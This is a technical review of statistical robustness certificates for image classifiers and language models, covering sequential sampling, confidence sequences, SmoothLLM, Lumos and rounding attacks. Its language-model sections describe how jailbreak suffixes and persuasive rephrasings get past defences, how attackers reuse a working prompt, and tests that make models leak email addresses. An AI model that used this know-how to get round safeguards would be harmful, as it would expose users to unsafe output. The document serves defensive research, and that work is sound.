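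On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour images in ten classes, with σ = 0.25 and a radius of 0.25, the first 100 copies settled 75% of the inputs, and only 3% reached the last stage. The procedure used about a twentieth of the samples that CERTIFY would. At a radius of 0.75, with a network trained to give more consistent answers under noise, it used about a fifth, and the third stage settled half the inputs. The fraction was larger because that radius requires a p_A above 99.87%, and at a quarter of alpha even unanimous votes can't establish this with fewer than about 6,140 copies. The first two stages could therefore refuse inputs but not certify them.

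The guarantee is valid, but each stage ignores the votes from earlier stages, even though the union bound would still hold if the votes were pooled. Voráček adds that splitting alpha equally hurts most at small sample sizes, and that an input needing more copies than the last stage provides can never be certified.

*Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) addresses services that report the largest radius they can. Its method roughly estimates p_A from a small first batch, then looks up how many copies the input needs for its radius to come within, say, 0.05 of what 100,000 copies would give. This cut the certification time in an ImageNet experiment from 962 minutes to 250. Inputs with a high p_A get the most copies, since their radius is limited mainly by the sample size. If a service instead certifies one fixed radius, inputs near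 the threshold need the most copies.

The published algorithm reuses the first batch of votes in the final bound at the full alpha, even though those votes helped determine the sample size. It also picks the leading class from the votes used for the bound. The effect is probably small when the first batch is a small part of the total, but the stated alpha no longer follows from the Clopper-Pearson guarantee. Computing the final bound only from fresh copies, for the class that led in the first batch, would fix both problems. A confidence sequence fixes them while discarding fewer copies, since only those used to pick the class must be left out.

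### How many samples the sequences save

Voráček compared both constructions with CERTIFYADP on CIFAR-10. The task was to decide whether an input is robust at a given radius, with σ = 1. Voráček then retrained the network and repeated the experiment. The table gives the average number of noisy copies per input.

| Radius | p_A required | Network | CERTIFYADP | Union bound | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
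| 0.5 | 69.1% | first | 1,976 | 635 | 531 |
| 1.25 | 89.4% | first | 3,593 | 2,557 | 2,169 |
| 2 | 97.7% | first | 4,623 | 2,670 | 2,130 |
| 0.5 | 69.1% | retrained | 4,150 | 2,665 | 2,206 |
| 1.25 | 89.4% | retrained | 2,266 | 1,674 | 1,665 |
| 2 | 97.7% | retrained | 4,760 | 3,717 | 3,932 |

On average, betting needed 73%, 40% and 54% fewer copies than CERTIFYADP at the three radii with the first network, and 47%, 27% and 17% fewer with the retrained network. These averages depend heavily on the few inputs near the threshold. If one input in a hundred needs 40,000 copies, those inputs alone add 400 to the average. A deployer should therefore measure the saving on the actual model and traffic. All the averages are still far below the conventional 100,000 copies.

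Computing time fell less than the number of copies did. At a radius of 0.5, the first network took 0.05 seconds per input with betting and 0.13 with CERTIFYADP, which took 2.6 times as long but used 3.7 times as many copies. Graphics processors run many copies at once, so stopping in the middle of a batch saves no time. Voráček reduced this waste by filling each batch with copies of several undecided inputs.

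A second experiment sampled until the whole interval for p_A was narrower than a target width. For a width of 0.01, the union-bound sequence took 197,628 copies on average and betting took 199,771, so the difference in their theoretical rates had little visible effect. The stages of CERTIFYADP took 768,560 copies.

### Newer work on radii and betting

Liang (2025), in *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing*, applies a betting-style sequence to classifiers that report a score between 0 and 1 for each class instead of a single vote. The main change is to bound the gap between the two leading scores directly, which avoids splitting alpha between separate bounds. Delattre and colleagues note that separate bounds need extra caution because they involve several interdependent quantities. On CIFAR-10, this change raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from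 15.7% to 17.3% with 100 samples, and from 32.2% to 32.9% with 500. The sample sizes were fixed, so the experiment did not test early stopping.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test early stopping on a larger scale in *ProCerDCL*, which checks whether a neural network still behaves correctly after a compiler has optimised it for speed. In one experiment, they look for the largest radius at which at most 1% of random perturbations change the label, a weaker property than resistance to every attack. Their confidence sequence averages over possible values of the probability with a Beta(½, ½) weighting, which gives exactly the same wealth as betting with the Krichevsky-Trofimov estimate. The alternative was to compute a Clopper-Pearson interval after every draw, with the error budget divided equally among as many as 22,105 checks.

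The confidence sequence needed 9% to 14% fewer draws in the four settings tested, for example 82,600 instead of 96,000 per search. The gain is modest because the correction, which divides the error level by 22,105, adds only 10 to the logarithm, and because the Clopper-Pearson interval is tighter than the betting interval at any single check.

In Li and colleagues' searches, a confidence sequence covers only one radius, because changing the radius changes the distribution of the perturbations. Each search tries up to 22 to 32 radii, and every one needs a new sequence with new draws. At a 1% error level per radius, the confidence in a whole search is only 68% to 78%. Dividing the 1% among the radii restores 99% confidence in the whole search, takes about 1.5 times as many draws, and changes the final radius by less than 1%.

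Randomized smoothing does not have this problem, because its noise is the same whatever radius the service wants to certify. One confidence sequence for p_A therefore covers all radii. The service can certify 0.2 after a few dozen copies, keep sampling, and certify 0.5 later, with a total error probability of alpha. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) uses a similar ordering for control systems, where enough evidence for one safety margin is also enough for every larger margin.

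### A bound that uses all of alpha

Voráček's third proposal, the randomised Clopper-Pearson bound, is for services that keep a fixed sample size. The ordinary bound never fails for an input with a p_A above α^(1/n). The randomised version removes this slack by drawing one extra random number W, uniformly between 0 and 1. If x copies out of n vote for "dog", the bound L is the value of p at which

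P(X > x) + W × P(X = x) = α

where X is the number of "dog" votes in n copies when each has probability p. With W at 1, this is the ordinary bound. Any smaller W gives a higher one.

For unanimous votes, the equation gives L = (α/W)^(1/n). With 100 copies and an α of 0.001, L is 93.3% if W is 1, 94.0% if W is 0.5, and 95.5% if W is 0.1. At σ = 0.5, the radii are 0.75, 0.78 and 0.85, respectively. For the input with a p_A of 95%, all 100 votes agree with a probability of 0.59%, and L is then too high if W is below 0.169. Multiplying 0.59% by 0.169 gives 0.1%, which is exactly α.

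The same calculation works for every p_A. Voráček proves that no valid bound is better at ruling out values below the true one. The gain is largest for small samples and nearly unanimous votes, where the ordinary bound caps the radius.

If the votes are unanimous and W is below alpha, no value of p satisfies the equation, so L has to be 1 and the formula gives an infinite radius. This happens for one in a thousand unanimous queries, or about 10,000 in ten million. Each of those certificates is false unless the smoothed classifier gives the same answer everywhere. A deployer can prevent infinite radii by capping the radius, since lowering a valid bound never makes it invalid. The service must also draw W only once per query, because anyone who could redraw it after seeing the votes would eventually get any radius they wanted.

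Over ten million queries, the randomised bound overestimates p_A 10,000 times on average, whatever the inputs. The ordinary bound usually overestimates it far less often if many inputs are very stable. The randomised bound is a poor choice for a service that reports the largest radius it can, since the radii are only slightly larger and overestimates are much more common. It does less harm to a service that certifies one fixed radius, because an overestimate matters there only if p_A is below the threshold.

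### Spending the saved samples on a smaller alpha

A confidence sequence limits the chance of error across all the looks at one input, but errors across inputs still add up. Ten million queries, each with its own sequence at an alpha of 0.001, can produce 10,000 false certificates on average. A sequence that runs over the results of many queries is a separate monitoring tool.

Repeated submissions of one photograph are an exception, because a confidence sequence lets the service store the vote count and continue from there instead of starting again. The total error probability is then at most 0.1% however often the photograph is submitted, compared with up to 63% for 1,000 fresh starts. An honest user who got an abstention also benefits, because the second attempt adds to the votes from the first. A slightly altered photograph still starts a new sequence.

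For distinct inputs, the remedy is to use a smaller α for each, and the saved samples help here. The wealth must reach 1/α, so the number of copies grows roughly in proportion to ln(1/α). Wald's 1940s theory of sequential tests implies that no method can avoid this growth. The table compares α = 10⁻³ with α = 10⁻⁹ for a radius of 0.5 and σ = 0.5. The fixed sample is the size that would give at least an even chance of a certificate if the service knew p_A in advance. The numbers are approximate except for the unanimous input.

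| True p_A | Fixed sample, 10⁻³ | Betting, 10⁻³ | Fixed sample, 10⁻⁹ | Betting, 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 | 55 | 120 | 138 |
| 95% | 100 | 170 | 330 | 420 |
| 85% | 17,000 | 44,000 | 64,000 | 94,000 |

Making alpha a million times smaller multiplies the number of copies betting needs by about 2.1 to 2.5. Not knowing the sample size in advance also adds proportionally fewer copies at the smaller alpha. For the input with a p_A of 85%, betting needs 2.6 times as many copies as the ideal fixed sample at the looser alpha and 1.5 times as many at the stricter one.

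Only certificates need the stricter level, because a wrong refusal leaves the user without a certificate but involves no false statement. The service can therefore refuse as soon as the wealth against the threshold reaches 1,000 with a vote share below the threshold, and issue a certificate only when the wealth reaches a billion. Inputs that are clearly not robust then require no more computation than before.

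If the 531 copies per input in Voráček's first experiment were for an alpha of 0.001, then an alpha of 10⁻⁹ would take at most about 1,600. Ten million inputs would then take up to about 16 billion runs of the network, and the probability that even one certificate is false would be at most 1%. CERTIFYADP used more copies per input, which would come to about 20 billion runs for ten million inputs, at an alpha that allows up to 10,000 false certificates. At a radius of 1.25, the stricter alpha would take up to 6,500 copies per input, which is more than CERTIFYADP needed at the looser alpha but about a fifteenth of the usual 100,000.

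## Certificates for language models

An image certificate covers every change below a certain Euclidean length. Text has no equally useful distance, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a request, while an attacker can rewrite a whole prompt and still ask for the same thing. Statistical guarantees for language models therefore take other forms.

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) randomly alters copies of a prompt and combines the answers by vote. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) samples many answers to one prompt and bounds the share that are invalid. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) draws random prompts from a defined population and estimates how often a model behaves well on them.

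| Design | Source of randomness | Main assumption | Certified quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | Characters changed in each copy of a prompt | The attack usually fails once enough characters change | Probability of a harmless reply to an attacked prompt |
| Chance-constrained inference | The model's sampled answers to one prompt | The answers are independent and the checker is right | Upper limit on the share of invalid answers to that prompt |
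| Lumos | Prompts drawn from a population | The draws are independent and the model doesn't change | Range for the average success rate over the population |

### SmoothLLM: a vote among altered prompts

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content that its developer trained it to refuse. One common kind adds a string of characters, found by automated search, to a harmful request. These strings tend to stop working when some of their characters are changed. SmoothLLM makes N copies of each prompt, replaces a fixed share of the characters in each copy at random, and runs the model on every copy. An automatic judge marks each answer as harmful or harmless, and the service returns an answer from the majority. A tie counts as harmless, so an attack succeeds only if it works on more than half of the copies.

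In Robey and colleagues' tests, the added strings succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2, both open models. Both rates fell below 1% with more than six copies and random replacements.

The accompanying certificate needs an assumption about the attack. A string is k-unstable if the attack fails exactly when at least k of the string's characters have changed. The probability that an attack works on one copy, call it b, is then a matter of counting. Suppose a prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the added string, and SmoothLLM replaces 24 characters in each copy. About ten replacements will fall in the string, and at least six of its characters will change in 97.5% of copies. If k is 6, b is 2.5%. Since the service alters each copy independently, the probability that the attack wins the vote is

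Σ C(N, j) bʲ (1 − b)ᴺ⁻ʲ, summed over all j greater than N/2

With ten copies, this is about one in 24 million. The defence probability is 1 minus this number.

Robey and colleagues describe k-instability, the assumption that an attack always fails after k character changes, as a simplification, and later measurements contradict it. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, generated attacks from 500 malicious prompts and measured how often they still worked after a given number of changes. The success rate fell roughly exponentially, then levelled off above zero. It fell more slowly and levelled off higher for attacks that rephrase a request persuasively, since a few wrong characters don't change what a sentence means. Assuming k-instability therefore makes the guarantee too strong, although the paper calls the assumption "overly conservative".

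### The revised certificate

Kumarappan and Mehrotra replace k-instability with a weaker condition. A string is (k, ε)-unstable if the attack still works on at most a fraction ε of the copies in which at least k of the string's characters have changed. The attack might always work on the remaining copies, so

b ≤ 1 − (1 − ε) × P(at least k changes)

The formula for the vote stays the same. To choose k and ε, the paper fits a curve to the measured success rates. For Llama 2 with random replacements, the curve is

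success rate after k changes ≈ 0.292 e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

In a worked example, an organisation wants a defence probability of at least 95% and accepts an ε of 5%. The curve falls below 5% at k = 6. With the same prompt lengths as above, b is at most 1 − 0.95 × 0.978 = 7.1%. (The revised formula gives 97.8% rather than the original formula's 97.5% because it ignores replacements that match the original character.) A tighter estimate in the paper uses the fitted curve for copies with fewer than six changes and lowers b to 5.0%. The paper then recommends ten copies.

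A defence probability of 95% allows 50,000 successful attacks per million attacked prompts. The formula gives far fewer for ten copies:

| Copies | Successes per million, b = 7.1% | Successes per million, b = 5.0% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71,000 | 50,400 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| 4 | 1,350 | 490 |
| 6 | 340 | 89 |
| 10 | 21 | 3 |

Two copies are enough to meet the 95% target. Three do worse, at about 7,400 per million in the last column, because two copies can tie and a tie counts as harmless. A deployer who uses ten copies might be tempted to claim three successful attacks per million.

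The data don't support that claim, because the fitted curve is an average over many attacks, while the formula treats b as the same for each of them. Suppose that 6.7% of attacks each work on three quarters of their copies and the rest never work. The average is still 5.0%, but a vote among ten copies lets through about 62,000 attacks per million, which is more than a single copy would let through and misses the 95% target. The floor of 0.013 could also mean two things. If every attack has a 1.3% chance of surviving on each copy, more copies will stop nearly all of them, but if 1.3% of attacks work whichever characters change, 13,000 per million will get through with any number of copies. Telling these cases apart would require altering each attack many times and estimating a separate b for each.

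The curve also starts at an attack success rate of only 31% when no characters have changed. If the fit is accurate at that point, most of the attacks in the average failed even on the original prompt. The average success rate after six changes is 4.4%, but it could be about 14% among attacks that work on the original prompt.

A more basic limitation is that ε comes from known attacks. An image certificate needs only the vote share on the input at hand, whereas SmoothLLM's guarantee depends on how the attack was made, which the service cannot observe. Kumarappan and Mehrotra say that a deployer would have to refit the curve for each combination of model and attack. They tested only 7-billion-parameter models and assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the random changes. Robey and colleagues tried one adaptive attack, optimised against a differentiable stand-in for SmoothLLM, and found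 it no stronger than the ordinary version. But their defence only halved the success of persuasive rephrasing on Vicuna and GPT-4.

Even where the assumption holds, the defence probability applies to a single attempt, so resubmission also helps an attacker here. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 14 attempts give the attacker a better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

The judge introduces errors too. When SmoothLLM replaces 20% of the characters, models often reply that the question is a jumble of unrelated words, and several judges count this reply as a jailbreak. The replacements also make the model worse at ordinary tasks. With 5% of characters changed and 20 copies, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Robey and colleagues suggest a variant that avoids most of this loss by answering the original prompt whenever the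 vote is harmless. The certificate doesn't cover that variant, because the formula describes answers to altered copies, and a working attack by definition succeeds on the original prompt.

### Sampling many answers to one prompt

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a correct answer one time and an invented one the next. Mohandas tries to certify that a prompt's violation rate, the probability of an invalid answer, is below a chosen limit. The service samples answers one at a time, and an automatic checker marks each as valid or invalid. After n answers, the interval for the violation rate is the observed rate plus or minus

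r = √(ln(2 log₂(2n)/δ) / (2n))

where δ is the allowed probability of error, like alpha for images. If the whole interval is at or below the limit, the service declares the prompt feasible, generates one more answer and returns it to the user. If the whole interval is above the limit, it declares the prompt infeasible and refuses. It also refuses if it reaches a maximum number of answers without a decision.

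Because the service checks the interval after every answer, the intervals have to form a confidence sequence, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ they contain the true value at every n. Mohandas claims that they do, citing Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, but the formula as printed does not have this property.

Hoeffding's inequality says that for one n chosen in advance, the observed rate is off by r or more with probability at most 2 exp(−2nr²). Substituting the printed radius gives δ/log₂(2n), which is δ/(k + 1) when n is 2ᵏ. Even if the service checked only at powers of two, the total would be

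δ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ...)

and this sum grows without limit. A valid schedule needs shares that add up to at most 1, a condition that *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (2025) writes out explicitly. *Time-Uniform Confidence Spheres for Means of Random Vectors* (2023) uses 1/(1.645(k + 1)²), for which the total is exactly 1. At n = 1,024, this share would make the radius about 21% wider than the printed one.

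The proof fails because the sum diverges. The claim could still be true, since the union bound is often pessimistic, but it is false when the violation rate is exactly 50%. At that rate, the law of the iterated logarithm puts the largest deviations of the observed rate at about √(ln ln n / (2n)), which is also the leading term of the printed radius. The sharper Kolmogorov-Erdős-Feller-Petrowsky test shows that the deviations exceed a radius of this form infinitely often, so the probability that every interval contains the true rate is zero instead of 1 − δ. If the limit is also 50%, then by symmetry a service that never stopped sampling would reach the wrong verdict half the time.

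### Does a maximum number of answers rescue the claim?

In practice the guarantee holds. Mohandas's experiments stop after 40 answers, with a limit of 40% and δ at 5%. The union bound over 40 checks would allow errors up to 46% of the time. But counting the possible sequences of valid and invalid answers shows that a prompt exactly at the limit has about a 0.5% chance of a wrong "infeasible", and a prompt just above it has less than a 0.1% chance of a wrong "feasible". The total error stays below δ, even though the error allowances for the individual checks add up to more than δ, because Hoeffding's inequality overstates the chance of a large error at each n and successive checks share most of their data. For a violation rate of 50%, the chance that any interval is wrong is below 4% by a normal approximation, even with a maximum of a million answers.

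The published theorem has no such maximum, so a deployer would need a different proof. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, describe a numerical method that bounds the crossing probability of any increasing, strictly concave boundary over a limited range, which could fill the gap. A simpler solution is to use a valid bound from the start. With the same limit and δ, the formulas give:

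| Bound | Valid for all n | Valid answers in a row to certify | Invalid answers in a row to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | No | 17 | 7 |
| Howard and colleagues' closed form | Yes | 24 | 10 |
| Hoeffding with a share of 6δ/(π²n²) for each n | Yes | 36 | 13 |
| Betting | Yes | 10 | 5 |

The closed form has a radius of 0.85 √((ln ln(2n) + 0.72 ln(10.4/δ))/n) for yes-or-no data. The third row follows *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026), which also combines Hoeffding's inequality with a summable schedule over n. The last row uses the betting method that Voráček applied to images, with invalid answers in place of votes. It is valid for all n and needs fewer answers than the printed formula.

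The reported experiments don't match the printed formula either. Mohandas tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on easy, medium and hard questions. The method classified all the easy questions as feasible after an average of 9.3 answers, and all the hard ones as infeasible after an average of 6.1. With the printed radius and settings, it would need at least 17 answers to reach "feasible" and at least 7 to reach "infeasible". The program must therefore have used a different radius or different settings, so the results are not evidence for the published procedure.

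### What the limit means for a service

A limit of 40% would allow four million invalid answers among ten million. A δ of 5% would also allow wrong verdicts on up to 500,000 of ten million different prompts, on average. Certifying a stricter limit with the printed radius requires many samples, because Hoeffding's inequality does not use the low variance of rare events. Certifying a violation rate of at most 1% would take about 32,000 valid answers in a row with that radius, compared with 680 with betting, and even 680 is a lot for a service that needs to return only one answer.

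The final answer is also newly generated, and the checker never runs on it. A service that can check 17 trial answers could also check the answer it returns and discard it if it fails. That would remove every violation the checker can detect, and sampling more answers doesn't help with the rest. The same question applies to SmoothLLM's judge, since a service that trusts it could return a harmless answer whenever there is one. Certifying the violation rate makes more sense when the check is too slow or expensive to run on live answers and a service wants to approve a standard prompt once before using it many times.

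The guarantee also requires the answers to be independent. Suppose a prompt has a violation rate of 50%, but the service caches its first answer and returns it 17 times. Half the time the cached answer is valid, and the service certifies the prompt from a single sample. Mohandas acknowledges this problem and suggests clearing caches or varying the prompts. But varying a prompt can change its violation rate, so the certificate would then apply to the mixture of variants.

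A statistically valid certificate also may not guarantee that an answer is correct. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift*, decide when a model can stop writing by comparing its word probabilities with those of a weaker model. Each time the method restarts, it uses a new share of δ from a schedule that sums to δ. But the method certifies only that enough information has accumulated. Even with an additional check for correctness, 10.9% of the stopped answers were wrong.

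### Lumos: a success rate over a population of prompts

Chaudhary and colleagues certify how a model behaves on average over a large set of possible prompts. Lumos is a programming language for describing such a set. A Lumos program samples related items from a graph, such as a drug and the diseases it treats, inserts them into a template, and sends the prompt to the model. A judge marks the response as desirable or not. After n independent runs, the program computes a Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability of a desirable response.

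Chaudhary and colleagues require external tools to be stateless and unchanging, because each run has to start from the same state and follow the same distribution. For instance, a language model that acts as the judge needs a new session for every run, and its provider must not update it before the runs are finished. The interval describes how often the judge approves, so the judge's mistakes affect it.

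The main experiments tested two vision-language models on simulated driving scenes, with 200 scenes for each combination of question and weather. These are the 95% intervals for the share of correct answers:

| Question | Model | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | LLaVA | 89–96% | 50–62% |
| Is a right turn possible? | Qwen2-VL | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| Must the vehicle stop? | LLaVA | 19–30% | 58–71% |
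| Must the vehicle stop? | Qwen2-VL | 49–61% | 79–90% |
| Does a building block the route? | LLaVA | 58–73% | 48–63% |
| Does a building block the route? | Qwen2-VL | 76–88% | 81–91% |

Qwen2-VL did very badly when asked whether a vehicle could turn right in rain. The abstract describes this as "incorrect and unsafe responses with at least 90% probability". But the correct answer was always yes, so the model's errors were to reject turns that were possible. In the published example, it advises against turning because of poor visibility. LLaVA's answers about stopping are more worrying, since its mistakes include telling a vehicle to drive on towards a barrier.

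On average, up to 0.6 of the twelve intervals could be wrong, but this doesn't cast doubt on the right-turn result because the gap between the two weather conditions there is very large.

A second experiment tested whether models reveal private email addresses when somebody adds random jailbreak instructions to a prompt. Chaudhary and colleagues sampled 50 sets of instructions for each of ten base prompts. For each set, a program computed bounds on the probability of a leak over all the responses the model could give. The researchers report with 95% confidence that Qwen-3 reveals an address at least 24% of the time. However, that figure averages ten separate bounds, each with a 2.5% chance of being wrong in the relevant direction, so the union bound supports only 75% confidence in it. When they instead judged one ordinary response per prompt, the interval for keeping the address private was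 94% to 99%. Both results can be right because they describe different ways of choosing the model's words, but users would normally encounter the second.

### How many clean tests a rare failure requires

Chaudhary and colleagues give a probability of at least 0.99 that a response is safe as an example of a safety requirement. A model that just meets it would produce 100,000 unsafe responses on average over ten million queries from the same population. The 99% here is the rate of safe responses, and the confidence in that rate is a separate number. In image certificates, 99% usually describes confidence in a statement about one input.

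Certifying a much higher rate takes very many tests. If a model fails with probability p, the probability of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on p. Because ln 20 is almost exactly 3, the bound is close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

| Certified success rate | Clean tests needed | Failures allowed in ten million queries, on average |
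|---|---|---|
| 99% | 299 | 100,000 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 10,000 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | 1,000 |
| 99.9999% | about 3 million | 10 |

One failure among the tests raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so claiming a failure rate of at most one in a million would then require about 4.7 million tests. Lumos uses two-sided intervals, which are slightly wider. With 200 prompts and no failures, the lower end of the interval would be 98.2%, so experiments of that size cannot certify the 99% in the paper's example.

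No statistical method can avoid this if the model is simply run on random prompts. A perfect model will always pass a million tests, but a model with a failure rate of one in a million will also pass them all 37% of the time. Image certificates can reach an alpha of 10⁻⁹ with a few hundred noisy copies because alpha is the error probability of a procedure that the deployer designs. But a language model's failure rate is a property of the model, which the deployer can only measure.

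### Agents and attackers

The rule of three requires independent tests, which are hard to get from agents, language models that carry out a task in many steps, using tools and reading the results. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that each step depends on the earlier ones, so the steps in a recorded run are not independent samples.

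Suppose a deployer records 100 runs of 50 steps each and finds no unsafe step. Treating all 5,000 steps as independent would give an upper bound of 0.06% per step. But suppose an early misunderstanding makes every step unsafe in 2% of runs. The true rate is then 2% per step, more than 30 times the bound, and there is still a 13% chance that all 100 recorded runs would be safe. The valid sample size is the 100 runs, which gives an upper bound of about 3% of runs.

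Bensalem and colleagues also argue that independence fails because the same instruction can lead to different plans. This part of their argument is weaker, since independent random draws also produce different outcomes from the same starting point. Lumos handles multi-turn conversations by counting each whole conversation as one observation. The same approach works for agents if every run starts from a fresh copy of the same environment, but it fails if runs share a memory, database or website that earlier runs have changed. It also makes testing slower, since three million clean tests would require three million complete tasks.

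Some methods tolerate dependence, including martingale bounds, bounds for processes whose memory fades, and e-processes, but Bensalem and colleagues say that nobody has yet extended them to runs of varying length across the several layers of checks they propose. The guarantee also weakens when estimates for separate checks are combined. If three checks each succeed with probability 99%, the guaranteed probability that all three succeed is only 97%, which allows up to 300,000 failures in ten million tasks. The three checks may fail together if they rely on the same model, and any update to the model requires collecting new runs and estimating everything again.

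An attacker breaks the sampling assumption by choosing prompts instead of drawing them at random. Suppose a model is safe on 99% of a population of prompts and answers each prompt the same way every time. Ordinary users who send ten million random prompts from that population will get about 100,000 unsafe responses. An attacker who finds one failing prompt can send it ten million times and get ten million unsafe responses. Chaudhary and colleagues include jailbreaks in the tested population, but this measures the jailbreaks' average success, weighted by how often each appears in that population, while an attacker will use the one that works best.

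CERTIFY's limit on false certificates holds even against an attacker who picks the prompts, but a certificate over a population gives no such limit. Chance-constrained inference applies to each prompt separately, so if its bound is valid, its error probability stays the same when an attacker picks the prompt. But it only limits how often the checker would reject the model's answers, so an attacker can still look for prompts whose harmful answers the checker accepts.

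## Failures that the stated error probability does not cover

Alpha limits the chance that random noise produces a misleading vote count. This limit holds only if the computer adds the noise exactly, the noise is random and Gaussian, and the certified model is the one in service. If one of these assumptions fails, it can fail for all ten million certificates at once. Lowering alpha from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁹ then only gives a more conservative estimate of the wrong quantity, so a service needs a separate allowance for these shared failures.

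### Rounding can leave a trace of the original image

The radius theorem assumes real numbers with unlimited digits. An attack shifts the distribution of noisy copies, but the new distribution overlaps the old one, so the votes at one point carry information about its neighbours. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits, and they round every sum. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) showed that this rounding can destroy the overlap.

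Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding noise of −8.13 to 8.24 gives 0.11. Noise near −8.13 has only two decimals, so every result near 0.11 that starts from 8.24 is a multiple of 0.01. Adding noise of 0.113 to 0 gives 0.113, which is not a multiple of 0.01, so a program that receives 0.113 can rule out 8.24 as the original value.

Voráček and Hein built a base classifier that outputs "yes" if its input could be the value 210/255 plus noise. With σ = 0.5, all 100,000 noisy copies of 210/255 get a "yes", and the Clopper-Pearson bound gives a radius of 1.9. (Their main reported figure of 1.26 uses a looser bound.) According to the theorem, at least 98% of the noisy copies of 0, which is 0.82 away, should also get a "yes". Only 46% do, so the smoothed classifier outputs "no" there and the certificate is false. An alpha of 10⁻⁹ would reduce the radius only to 1.8. To bring it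 below 0.82, alpha would have to be about 10⁻²²⁰⁰.

This problem is worse for images, because every colour value leaves its own trace. For a typical CIFAR-10 image, Voráček and Hein found a neighbour that differs by at most two levels in each colour value and whose noisy copies almost never match the original's. Among 100,000 noisy copies of the original, the chance that even one could also have come from the neighbour is about 1 in 100. They then built a classifier with 100% certified accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 3, although every one of these images has an adversarial example within a distance of 1.

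These classifiers are deliberate fakes, and on ordinary networks Voráček and Hein found almost no difference between standard certificates and ones that account for rounding. For their main CIFAR-10 model, the two certified accuracies never differed by more than 0.4 percentage points. The realistic danger is a supplier who knows the test images and wants to pass an audit. Voráček and Hein compare this to the diesel scandal, in which carmakers' software recognised the laboratory test. A deployer who trained the model in-house faces much less risk, but the theorem doesn't cover that deployer's certificates either.

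### The repair and its price

Voráček and Hein's repair rounds each noisy image to a grid of whole colour levels before the network sees it, which erases the trace. The rounding becomes part of the base classifier, so the theorem applies again. Standard software also makes small errors when it generates Gaussian noise, so the repaired procedure instead draws a random 64-bit integer and looks up the corresponding whole-number change in a table computed with exact arithmetic. If an integer falls exactly on a boundary in the table, that noisy copy counts as a vote against the class. The probability that this happens at least once in 100,000 copies of an ImageNet photograph is at most 4 in a million. For the fake classifier above, the repaired procedure correctly certifies a radius of 0.6.

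The paper describes the extra cost as negligible, but this is true only if the service reuses the same noise for every image:

| Seconds per image | Standard | Repaired, reused noise | Repaired, fresh noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 100,000 copies | 9.82 | 9.87 | 31.70 |
| ImageNet, 10,000 copies | 8.65 | 8.67 | 129 |

A live service needs fresh noise, so the repair would raise the computing time for ten million ImageNet photographs from 2.7 processor-years to 41. Voráček and Hein call the slow sampling an implementation issue, and a faster table lookup would probably remove much of the added time.

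### A reported attack that luck could explain

In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) reported that rounding also breaks certificates for ordinary networks. They certified images of the handwritten digits 0 and 1 with alpha set to 0.1%. For each image, they looked for a direction in which the base classifier's prediction changes, moved the image almost to the edge of the certified radius, and tried 1,000 candidates that differed only in the last digits of their pixel values. They counted a success if the sampled majority vote changed for any candidate. With σ = 7 and 100 noisy copies per vote, they succeeded on 220 of 1,042 certified images, or 21%.

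Voráček and Hein could not reproduce this result. They object that it could be due to a few lucky votes among so many candidates. The 1,000 candidates are nearly identical, so for an ordinary network, testing them amounts to repeating the same vote 1,000 times. Near the edge of a true certificate, the certified class may keep only a small majority, and luck then goes a long way:

| True share of the certified class | Chance that it gets fewer than 50 of 100 votes | Chance of this at least once in 1,000 tries |
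|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.0009% | 0.9% |
| 65% | 0.07% | 52% |
| 60% | 1.7% | almost 100% |

Testing the attacker's candidates raises the same multiple-testing problem. With a Bonferroni correction for the 1,000 candidates and a total error probability of 0.1%, at least 74 of the 100 votes would have to go against the certified class, instead of a bare majority.

The results also point towards luck. When Jin and colleagues used 10,000 copies instead of 100, their success rate fell from 8.81% to 0.38% at σ = 3, and from 21.11% to 4.79% at σ = 7. Rounding errors don't shrink when a service draws more copies, and the certified radius moves closer to its true limit, which should make a rounding attack easier. The 4.79% could still be luck if the certified class kept less than about 52% of the vote at those candidates, which is plausible so close to the edge.

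Jin and colleagues argue that alpha accounts for sampling error but not for rounding, so any attack that succeeds through rounding is a real violation. They acknowledge that they did not study how their success rate relates to alpha. Their case is much stronger for certificates that involve no sampling. In one test, an exact solver certified 1,531 of 9,671 images at a distance where the researchers already had a counterexample, which sampling error cannot explain. But the violations can be tiny. In one example, the certified radius and the attack's length agree to twelve decimal places.

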